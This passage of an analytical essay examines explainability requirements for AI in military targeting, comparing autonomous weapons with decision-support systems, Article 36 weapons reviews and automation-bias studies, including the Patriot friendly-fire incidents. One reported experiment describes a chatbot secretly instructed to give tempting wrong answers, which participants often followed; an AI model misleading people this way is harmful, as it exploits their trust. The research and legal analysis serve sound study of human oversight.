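The comparison with a dog also has limits. A handler can spend years with the same dog, while a missile flies only once. Soldiers could get to know that type of missile instead, but what they learn may soon be out of date if developers keep changing it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version.

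Wood and Rebera are more cautious about opacity in this later paper. They argue that users who do not know which mistakes a weapon could make may be unable to set limits that would prevent those mistakes, such as keeping the weapon away from certain places. They conclude that, other things being equal, commanders should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They still put more weight on a commander's judgement than on explanations, but accept that explainability can help a commander decide what limits to set.

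Wood's objection is weakest for the duties after an attack, when engineers, investigators, judges and the victims' families can all read an explanation. Wood says that explanations help engineers find faults. For mistakes, he suggests holding the handler responsible, as one might if a combat dog attacked the wrong person. That seems fair if the handler took a dog with a known bad temper into a crowd, but it is much harder to justify if nobody could have known how the weapon would behave. Predictability does not solve this problem, because the attacks that most need investigating are often the ones that nobody predicted.

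### Are human decisions any clearer?

Kovite objects that people are opaque too. She describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. Asked why, they talked about the box or said their mothers used it, and none of them mentioned the words. In another experiment, people picked the more attractive of two women from photographs. The experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed only a quarter of the time. Otherwise they readily gave reasons for choosing it.

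Kovite thinks soldiers are no different. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He later explained that five missiles were too few for a real attack, that the warning system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and Kovite suspects that it influenced him more than his stated reasons, though she has no way of knowing that. She also reports that people can identify what influenced them when it was noticeable and they thought it plausible that it would matter. The number of missiles on Petrov's screen surely met both conditions, so he may have understood his decision fairly well.

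Other research supports her general point. Heller cites a study in which trained naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios. They tended to remember more of the information that supported their final conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees. An officer may therefore sincerely give a distorted account of a mistaken shootdown. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* concludes more broadly that critics may expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent people are.

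Kovite even suggests that a commander might learn more from a machine than from a soldier, if engineers can build AI systems that accurately explain their own outputs. This depends heavily on whether the explanations really are accurate.

Peters (2022) replies in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that human and machine decisions are not equally opaque, because giving reasons affects how people behave afterwards. A soldier who says "I fired because he was carrying a rifle" has some reason to look for a rifle next time, and comrades can object if he fires at someone without one. So even if the explanation was not quite true of the first shot, it may become true of later ones. An AI system that explains its outputs does not regulate itself in this way. A classifier may highlight the part of a picture that raised its score, but unless someone changes the weights, it will score the next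 picture the same way.

Peters's reply shows why poor self-knowledge is less harmful in people than one might expect, even though it does not make the soldier's account of the first shot any more accurate. It also shows why a machine's explanation has to be accurate to be useful. The machine will not change its behavior to fit the explanation, so engineers have to correct it, and a false explanation will lead them to change the wrong thing. A fault in a classifier is also present in every missile that uses it, whereas a soldier's bad habit mostly affects that soldier's decisions. Kovite gives good reasons to distrust human explanations, but they do not justify doing without explanations of machines.

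### Five separate reasons

People may call for explainable autonomous weapons for any of these reasons, which do not all require the same kind of explanation.

1. Foreseeing effects. Those who choose a weapon need to know how it will behave where they send it. If they can predict this well, they may not need to know why.
2. Testing before use. Testers and legal reviewers cannot try every situation, so they need to know whether the weapon reaches right answers for reasons that will hold elsewhere.
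3. Judging a particular attack. A commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage at a specific time and place. This takes a usable account of the weapon's limits, but not of its inner workings.
4. Investigating afterwards. Investigators need the cause of an error so that engineers can correct it in every weapon with the same software, and so that courts can decide who should have foreseen it.
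5. Owing reasons. Commanders should be able to answer for the deaths they cause, and armies owe the people they harm an account that those people can understand and dispute.

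## Which of those reasons still hold when a person takes the decision?

Three of the reasons for making autonomous weapons explainable apply before or during an attack: foreseeing effects, testing before use and judging a particular attack. Blanchard and Bruun compare the risks and legal problems of autonomous weapons with those of decision-support systems. Their comparison suggests that when a person takes the decision, being able to foresee what the machine will do matters less, while that person's understanding of its output may matter more.

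### Foreseeing what the machine will do

Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from an autonomous weapon's mistakes direct. With decision support the risk is indirect, because a person has to act on a mistake before it harms anyone. Armies can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area and hours of operation, or give an operator a way to stop it. With decision support, the main concern is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

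The two also differ in when people make the legal judgement. Anyone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge distinction and proportionality beforehand, and that judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon finds a target. Suppose a commander launches the tank-hunting missile at dawn, when only tanks are in the valley, and farmers drive out to their fields an hour later. Before launching, the commander had to foresee both what the farmers would do and how the classifier would respond to their tractors. An officer who sees the same classifier's output on a screen makes the judgement after it has labelled the vehicle, and can check the valley again first. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that decision-support systems do not directly raise the same concern about foreseeing and controlling a machine's behaviour.

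That seems right for any single strike. But a commander who adopts such software for a whole campaign still needs to foresee its errors. Suppose it proposes 1,000 vehicles as targets and 50 are tractors. If officers catch four out of five of these mistakes, ten tractors will stay on the list. Before relying on the software, the commander should have a rough idea of both the error rate and the share of errors caught. Tests of the classifier can provide the first, while the second depends on how well people spot a machine's mistakes. Estimating them doesn't require knowing *why* the software confuses tractors with tanks, so this reason mainly supports requiring predictability.

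### Judging a particular attack

An officer may use information from decision-support software to make judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions. A mistake in the software's output can therefore lead to a mistake in the officer's legal reasoning, even though the software applies no force.

The first reason concerns distinction. In *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, Klonowska (2026) argues that confidence scores do not translate directly into the legal concept of doubt, and she warns against reading a score of, say, 0.85 as a measure of how much doubt remains about a target. Such scores cannot reliably represent a decision-maker's certainty without an understanding of the system in its context of use. Her doctoral thesis draws on interviews with military practitioners in the United States and the Netherlands.

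Suppose the classifier flags 90% of tanks and 5% of tractors. In a valley with 10 tanks and 200 tractors, it will flag 9 tanks and 10 tractors, so more than half of its proposals will be wrong. In a valley with 100 tanks and 20 tractors, it will flag 90 tanks and 1 tractor, so almost every proposal will be right. The classifier has the same error rates in both valleys, but an officer in the first has much more reason to doubt its proposals.

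Klonowska found that armed forces struggle to interpret these scores, which often frustrate users. Some forces are experimenting with preset thresholds so that users reject the system less often. This may make the screen easier to use, but whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt is acceptable for everyone who sees the results.

Knowing how many tractors are in the valley helps the officer decide how much to trust the classifier in general, while an explanation of a particular output can help the officer judge that vehicle. If the software shows that a long, thin shape at the front raised the score, the officer can zoom in and see whether it is a gun barrel or the arm of a loader. This only works if the software has correctly identified what raised the score. With only the score, the officer has to accept the label or start again from the picture.

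Proportionality requires a different kind of explanation. Suppose the software estimates that eleven civilians are in the building next to the target. The estimate probably leaves out small children if the software counted mobile phones, and it may be wrong for a strike this afternoon if the data is from last night. An officer who knows how the software produced the estimate can correct for these errors, or at least recognise that the estimate is too unreliable to use.

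Software that labelled the whole attack "proportionate" would be harder to justify. The law gives no unit for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, and leaves the comparison to the judgement of a reasonable commander. A program trained on past attacks could at best show that this one resembles attacks that earlier commanders approved. A commander who adopted the program's label would not have weighed the harm against the advantage. Even a good explanation of the program's output would not solve this, because it would only explain the resemblance to past attacks, and the commander needs reasons based on the harm and advantage expected from this one.

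When officers take precautions in attack, an explanation can show them whether the information they use to verify a target is independent of the data the software used. Suppose the software flags a man mainly because his phone was near a weapons store, and an officer then treats a report that places him near the store as confirmation. If the report relies on the same phone data, the officer has counted one piece of evidence twice. An officer who knew why the software had flagged the man could look for other evidence, such as drone footage.

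In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the researcher Anna Greipl describes how a system's wrong output can influence a person's legal judgement. A system that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian who uses a walking aid, because its training data included few such people. An officer still decides whether that person is a combatant in law, but the warning may affect the decision. Greipl thinks users are likely to miss the mistake when the output matches their own assumptions. If they could see that the person's gait had caused the alert, they would at least know what to question.

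Decision-support systems also affect what officers do not see. They are designed to filter out what seems irrelevant, so, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, a misleading picture can result from a design choice as well as from a malfunction. Klonowska describes a similar problem with AI dashboards, which suppliers promote as a "single pane of glass" that combines many streams of data. Her example is Task Force 59, a United States unit whose dashboard depended on separate systems from many private companies. She considers such a layered arrangement very hard to make transparent. An explanation of one classifier's score would not tell an officer whether another program had removed a school from the map.

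### How is opaque software different from an informant?

There is a good argument that none of this justifies a special requirement for software. Commanders have always relied on sources they cannot fully explain. An informant may refuse to say how he knows that a house contains weapons. An experienced analyst may recognise a camouflaged launcher in a photograph but be unable to say what gave it away. Few officers could describe how a radar turns echoes into a track on a screen. The law lets commanders use all these sources and requires their decisions to be reasonable given the information they have at the time. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law also lets people rely on automated tools to inform these decisions, within limits.

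The commander can often treat the software's output as a tip and check it. Once a drone shows men loading a mortar in the yard, it no longer matters why the software flagged the house, even if it did so by luck. If tests show that an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than human analysts, a commander who refuses to use it may cause more civilian deaths, so the duty to take feasible precautions could count in favour of using it.

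This argument is convincing where officers have a good independent way to check the output. It is less convincing as a general comparison, because armies also question their informants and analysts. NATO intelligence staff commonly grade the reliability of a source from A to F and, separately, the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. Tests could earn a classifier a good grade for reliability, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was right about a particular vehicle. A handler can ask an informant when he saw the weapons and who else was there. An analyst can point to part of a photograph, and a colleague can disagree. Officers who do not understand radar can ask engineers which conditions produce false tracks. An opaque classifier allows much less of this questioning.

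As with missiles, frequent retraining makes the software's track record less useful. Klonowska calls the continual modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of military AI "techno-legal tinkering" and reports that software engineers already adjust systems at the front to keep them working. By contrast, a human analyst usually gets better with experience, or at least stays recognisably the same person.

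Scale also matters. A few informants might suggest a handful of targets in a week, while software may propose hundreds. If the number of people checking them stays the same, each target gets less attention, and the checkers may no longer have the chance to verify it, which was the reason they didn't need an explanation.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that decision-support systems are harmless because they only assist people. Drawing on Israel's reported use of them in Gaza, they argue that these systems are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement" in legally significant decisions. Software that has ranked every building in a district may determine which buildings anyone considers, whereas an informant usually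 just gives the commander one more thing to consider.

Klonowska also thinks that AI can constrain judgement during attacks, since users can hardly contest and verify every output. She proposes a standard of *reasonable reliance*, under which commanders should actively question whether it is reasonable to rely on the system in their situation. Like the comparison with informants, this standard places the duty on the commander, but it also requires the commander to understand the software.

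As the comparison with informants shows, reasonable reliance does not always require an account of the software's reasoning. A commander might meet the standard with good test results from similar conditions and a second source for each target. But the comparison does not show that a commander can do without an explanation when there is no time, no second source and no relevant test.

### An explanation needs a reader

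Wood objected to explainable autonomous weapons because nobody can read an explanation while a weapon operates unsupervised. That objection doesn't apply to decision support, where an officer reviews the output before anyone attacks and an explanation can still change what happens. So if explanations are useful at all during operations, they should be more useful for systems that advise people than for weapons that act alone.

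During operations, explanations are more useful for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons, because users could read them in time to act on them. Yet in the Geneva talks, states argued about whether to require explainability for autonomous weapons, and their drafts left out decision-support systems. Outside operations, explanations are useful for both, since engineers can use them to repair a system and investigators can use them after an attack.

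The two categories also overlap. A person who supervises an autonomous weapon and can veto its attacks might benefit from an explanation if there is time to read it. An officer using decision support against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act and could make little use of an explanation. Explanations are likely to be most useful when staff have hours or days to develop a target.

An explanation also has to reach the people who act on it. Software may nominate a building on Monday, a committee may approve it on Wednesday, and a pilot may attack it on Friday. If the explanation stays on the analyst's computer, the committee and the pilot cannot use it. If the software relied on vehicles parked outside, the pilot would want to know that they had since left. An explanation for decision support should therefore accompany the target through the targeting cycle.

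Part of Wood's objection still applies, since he also warned that explanations may give soldiers false confidence. Someone who accepts every plausible explanation may do worse than someone who gets none and stays suspicious. The reversal shows that an explanation can help the person who decides, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Does decision-support software need a weapons review?

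Testing before use still matters when a person takes the decision, because the classifier that learned to recognise snow has the same fault on a screen as in a missile. An officer may notice the fault in one picture, but testers could find it before hundreds of officers have to spot it themselves. It is less clear whether the law requires a weapons review, in which lawyers would examine the test results.

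The drafters of Article 36 did not define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare". Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that states and scholars have disagreed considerably about the article's scope ever since. An autonomous weapon is plainly a weapon, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether the article covers decision-support systems, especially when they are only software components.

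They report that the ICRC counts decision-support software as a "means" of warfare if it is part of a weapon platform, and as a "method" if it influences how an army uses its weapons. On this reading, the tank classifier needs a review as a means if it runs in a gunner's sight, and as a method if intelligence staff use it on a separate computer to decide where to send missiles.

The reading of "means" is fairly easy to accept, since the classifier in the sight helps the gunner aim. The reading of "method" could cover even weather forecasts, road maps and ammunition spreadsheets, since they all influence how armies use weapons, but nobody expects lawyers to review each of them under Article 36. Without some limit, the duty to review would become impossible to carry out or a mere formality.

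Klonowska suggested a possible limit in a post on the ICRC (2022) blog. She argued that the meaning of Article 36 had widened as technology changed, to include systems that cause harm indirectly through a chain of effects. She excluded cyber espionage because it only collects information passively, but counted technologies that turn such information into "active disruption" as "means of warfare". By analogy, a database of intercepted calls would not need a review, but a program that used the calls to produce a list of people to attack probably would. Her chapter *Article 36*, in the 2020 volume of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, gives a similar reason for taking decision support seriously, which is that even systems that do not carry out attacks can contribute to the "co-production of hostilities".

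This limit is more workable, but some cases still fall in between. A program that sorts the calls by how suspicious they sound does more than collect them but does not propose a target. Blanchard and Bruun note that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

Another difficulty is that the method of warfare is really what people do with a program, such as having two analysts check each building it nominates before attacking, rather than the program itself. If reviewers followed the ICRC's reading, they would have to examine the number of checks, the time available for each and the training of the people involved. That would be sensible, because the same software could be fairly safe when two analysts check its output carefully and dangerous when a single analyst is rushed. But an army could change the method by order, without changing the software, and would then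 need another review.

A review would probably not ban much decision-support software outright, since software that only gives advice is seldom unlawful in all circumstances. The review would mainly set conditions, such as forbidding staff to use the classifier in snow. Buchan thinks reviews can also help inform commanders about how to use AI lawfully. For this, reviewers need to understand the technology and the test results well, which usually means working closely with engineers. He warns that this is harder when the system is a black box.

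Frequent updates make the task even harder. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said that engineers constantly change the interface, data and models of these systems while working alongside commanders. She also said that people usually cannot test the updated versions adequately, and that a small change to the code can have big consequences. A lawyer who approved the software in March may know little about the version in use in June. If reviewers knew which features of a picture the classifier relied on, they could at least check whether it still relied on the same ones after an update.

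Even a settled interpretation of Article 36 would have limited effect. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 were known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy, and Israel has called reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare.

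The ICRC also derives a duty to review weapons from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the law and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before an army fields a new weapon, means or method, though he considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. The Article 1 duty would bind states outside the Protocol, but lawyers would still have to decide whether advice from software is a means or method of warfare.

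### When support becomes a decision in all but name

So far, the person receiving the software's recommendations has been able to disagree with them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this may not last. Speed and automation bias can lead an operator to approve recommendations passively, and the army is then in effect using its decision-support system as an autonomous weapon.

They name several circumstances that make this more or less likely. One is the environment, since mistakes are easier to foresee in a static, well-observed place than in a crowded, changing one. Another is what the software connects to. Some experimental systems link AI directly to fire control and automatically cue a weapon for the operator, so a wrong label can lead to an attack faster and with less effort. How the work is organised also matters, including who may authorise an attack, under what conditions and after which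 checks.

An officer's signature is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision. Suppose an officer receives forty proposals an hour, which leaves ninety seconds for each. If the officer sees only a score and has no other source of information, the only way to disagree is to refuse targets at random or on a hunch. Another officer may have the same software, but also a day for each target, live footage and a colleague whose job is to argue against the strike. Both officers are humans in the loop, but only the second has much basis for deciding whether to strike.

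Trainers could test whether officers check the software's proposals by inserting known mistakes into an exercise and seeing whether officers reject them. They could learn more this way than from the approval rate, because a rate of 99% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it. It would also help to ask whether officers had the time, information and authority to reject a proposal.

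If they did not, all the reasons that apply to autonomous weapons would apply again. Nobody would independently judge the machine's output before the attack, so it would again be important to foresee what the machine will do. The commander who set up this arrangement would need to know in advance how the software behaves in that area, much like a commander launching a missile. The Geneva texts would still not cover the software.

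### A credit score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has already considered how data-protection law applies to influential advice that leaves the formal decision to someone else. In December 2023, it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

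The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

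The Court relied partly on people's right under the regulation to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have to ask the bank, which generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

A similar gap can arise in targeting. The officer who approves a strike may not know why the software nominated the building, while the company or intelligence unit that built the software can say it only gave advice. The ruling suggests looking at how much the officer's decision actually depends on the score, whatever the official procedure says. An officer with ninety seconds and no other source of information would then be in much the same position as the bank.

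The ruling does not govern targeting. The regulation excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as those concerning national security, and it protects people who can ask for information and contest a decision. A person on a target list normally doesn't know about the list and cannot appeal. The law of war also has a different purpose and focuses on whoever plans or decides on an attack. In the SCHUFA case, treating the score as a decision gave the agency duties that it had tried to avoid. In war, treating a score as a decision could give a commander an excuse, because he could claim that the software had already decided. An army that borrowed the Court's reasoning would have to extend duties to those who supply the score without reducing the duties of the officer who acts on it.

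## How reliably do people catch a machine's wrong recommendation?

A person can only correct a faulty recommendation if they notice the fault. When the tank classifier labels a tractor as a tank, the farmer's life depends on whether the officer at the screen catches the mistake. Psychologists have studied such checking since the 1990s, often with pilots, and researchers have recently begun to test it with military tasks.

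### How automation bias works

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission when he acts on a wrong output, for example by calling in artillery on a tractor that the software has labeled "tank". He makes an error of omission if the software fails to mark a school next to the target and he therefore doesn't look for one. Errors of omission are often harder to catch, since nothing on the screen looks suspicious.

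Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, distinguishes automation bias from complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely because one assumes it is working. The two often occur together. For example, an officer who has stopped checking the drone footage has no evidence to weigh against the machine's label.

Coco summarises experiments in which people performed the same task with or without an automated aid. Those with the aid did better as long as it worked. When it made a mistake, they did worse than people who had no aid, even though they were free to ignore it. Pilots also relied too much on systems such as engine-fire detectors, even after learning that the systems could fail. A warning in the user manual may therefore do little to keep officers alert.

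People are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation from a machine with a good record. If the classifier has been right 200 times in a row, the officer has good reason to expect it to be right again and has had no practice in catching its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

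People are also more likely to miss a machine's errors when they have to monitor it while doing other tasks by hand, such as answering the radio. Time pressure can leave them no chance to consult a second source. Giving people less to do has its own risks. Coco reports that they tend to trust a machine more when they have a smaller part in the work. They may also lose the skill they need to check it. An officer who has used the classifier to identify every vehicle for two years may no longer be good at telling when it is wrong.

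Researchers have found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and it can occur even when people have plenty of time to decide. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people relying on the system had time to question it, and there was substantial evidence that it was wrong, but they still found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

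### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct machine advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research in which people often used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. It also cites research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's in structured tasks, so neither tendency is universal.

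In targeting, distrusting the software is a safer mistake than trusting it too much only when the software proposes an attack. An officer who ignores a correct recommendation to strike a tank leaves it alone. But if the classifier correctly labels a vehicle as a tractor and the officer insists that it is a tank, the officer may order a strike that kills the farmer.

### A simple model

The earlier example of 1,000 nominated vehicles follows a simple formula:

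Wrong attacks = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of nominations, e is the share that are wrong, and d is the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | N | e | d | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acting alone | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Reviewer who approves almost everything | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 90 |
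| Careful reviewer, faster work | 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Better software, more trusting reviewer | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 40 |

The reviewer who approves almost every recommendation is a human in the loop, but prevents only 10 of the 100 wrong attacks that an autonomous weapon would make.

If faster work triples the number of nominations, even the careful reviewer lets through 120 wrong ones, more than the weapon attacked when acting alone on the original 1,000. To get back to 40, the reviewer would have to catch about 87% of the wrong nominations. That would be difficult with the same number of staff, who would have a third of the time for each nomination. Three times as many wrong attacks will probably kill about three times as many people, even though the share of attacks that are wrong has not changed.

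In the last row, engineers have halved the software's error rate, but the reviewer now trusts it so much that d has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. The number of wrong attacks is the same as with the worse software. Trust may not rise this fast in practice, but a commander can't assume that wrong attacks will fall in proportion to the software's error rate.

The model leaves out correct nominations that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who tossed a coin would have a d of 0.5 and halve the number of wrong attacks, but would also reject about 450 of the 900 correct nominations. An army needs appropriate reliance, which means rejecting wrong nominations much more often than correct ones. The model also leaves out errors of omission, such as the unmarked school, and gives an attack on an empty shed the same weight as one on a full apartment building.

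### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

None of the published experiments described here measured d for targeting staff using a real decision-support system. The closest asked people to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by a set of features and practised five times, with feedback. They then tried to identify ten more aircraft, each shown for seven or ten seconds with some features partly or fully hidden. After each answer they usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and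 trained or as still in testing and training.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. Their estimated chance of changing it after advice from the AI depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

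If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course might make them rely on AI more before further training made them more careful. But the survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so it can't show that a person's reliance on AI would change this way with training. The high-knowledge end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants fully answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

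Participants who changed their answers were also not necessarily making a mistake, since someone who can barely do the task has good reason to accept help. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Those with perfect practice scores switched less after AI advice, about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. The survey is therefore better evidence of who relies on advice than of how often trained staff would miss an error.

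### How West Point cadets compared

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets training to become army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The study measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the advice was right about half the time. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and AI background.

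A d of 0.92, which would mean that cadets catch about 92% of a machine's errors, is too high. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as *all* the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. The 8.3% does not include these cadets, because they misidentified the aircraft without switching. In targeting, they would have approved a wrong nomination.

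The results on algorithm aversion have a similar problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the advice was right in only about half the rounds, so these figures would mean people rejected right advice about nine times out of ten. The count probably includes many rounds in which people kept their answer because the AI had agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

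The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They still followed wrong advice at a different rate after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, and no other factor measured, including AI background, clearly predicted mistakes. The researchers suspect that military education and training helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also took part three years after the public, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey.

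Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but in this experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a classifier has passed its tests might similarly trust it in snow, even though nobody tested it in those conditions.

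The cadets treated advice much the same whether it came from an AI or a human. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to defer to a colleague who seems competent. This supports the comparison between software and informants.

Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to the conditions targeting staff work under, but the resemblance is still weak. The cadets were about 22 years old and had volunteered for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit. They had not spent months with a system that was nearly always right, and they were not in danger. The experiment is good evidence that people with military training need not be more gullible than civilians, but it does not show how many errors they would catch during a war.

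### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, found far more reliance on a machine. They gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

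People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who followed its wrong answers would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. The 80% still matters for review, because reviewers are meant to catch mistakes even if they would have made the same ones alone.

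A second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33% when people worked without the chatbot. It hardly affected how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which was about 75% without the limit and 72% with it. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to override a wrong answer and get the puzzle right, but the size of this effect was very uncertain.

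In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. Even the higher rate is below the 60% assumed for the hypothetical careful reviewer. Targeting staff have much stronger reasons to care about being right, but they rarely get immediate feedback. They may learn days later whether a building contained weapons, or never find out.

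These results apply only loosely to targeting staff. The participants were not experts, and a puzzle is not much like a drone image. The chatbot's mistakes were also the ones people are most inclined to make themselves. Some classifier errors would be easier to catch, such as a "tank" label on a red tractor in plain view. Others might match what an officer already expects to see, and the puzzle results are more relevant to those.

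### Why the experiments differ

People followed wrong advice much less often in the aircraft experiments than in the puzzles. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because Shaw and Nave counted only cases in which people had chosen to ask the chatbot. The timing of the advice probably matters too. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they received any advice, while those doing the puzzles could ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem.

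Target nomination is usually more like the puzzles, because the software puts a building on the list and the officer first sees it as a proposed target. If answering before seeing the machine's recommendation protects people from its mistakes, the cadets' results may overstate how often officers would catch a wrong nomination. An experiment could test this by showing half the officers the label first and the other half the picture first.

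The experiments may also overstate how reliably people catch errors, because the machine was wrong about half the time in all of them. No army would keep using a classifier that bad. With a better one, an officer might see a single error in a week, after hundreds of correct labels. Research on past reliability suggests that people would then be less watchful than they were in these studies.

### What happened to the Patriot crews

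Air defence crews have missed such errors in war. On 22 March 2003, before it shot down the US Navy F-18, Patriot mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. Coco reports that Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but trusted it, partly because they were poorly trained. They shot down the Tornado, killing both of its crew members.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. In that mode it was a decision-support system, and having a person in the loop did not prevent the mistake. They count three incidents instead of the usual two because they include one in which a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

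The Army was more cautious when it first introduced Patriot. Hawley recalls that its guidance then was not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects to hit. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft that were harder to tell apart. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable for such targets because the program could not reliably handle ambiguous cases.

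Then, in the Gulf War of 1991, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble, but the warning had no effect. By 2002, Army guidance made that mode the default. Good results against missiles had led the Army to trust the system against aircraft too, which its record did not justify.

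Training reinforced that trust. Critics cited by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita said that it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement and taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Automation bias can therefore come from an organisation as well as from the person at the console, and replacing that person would not have fixed it.

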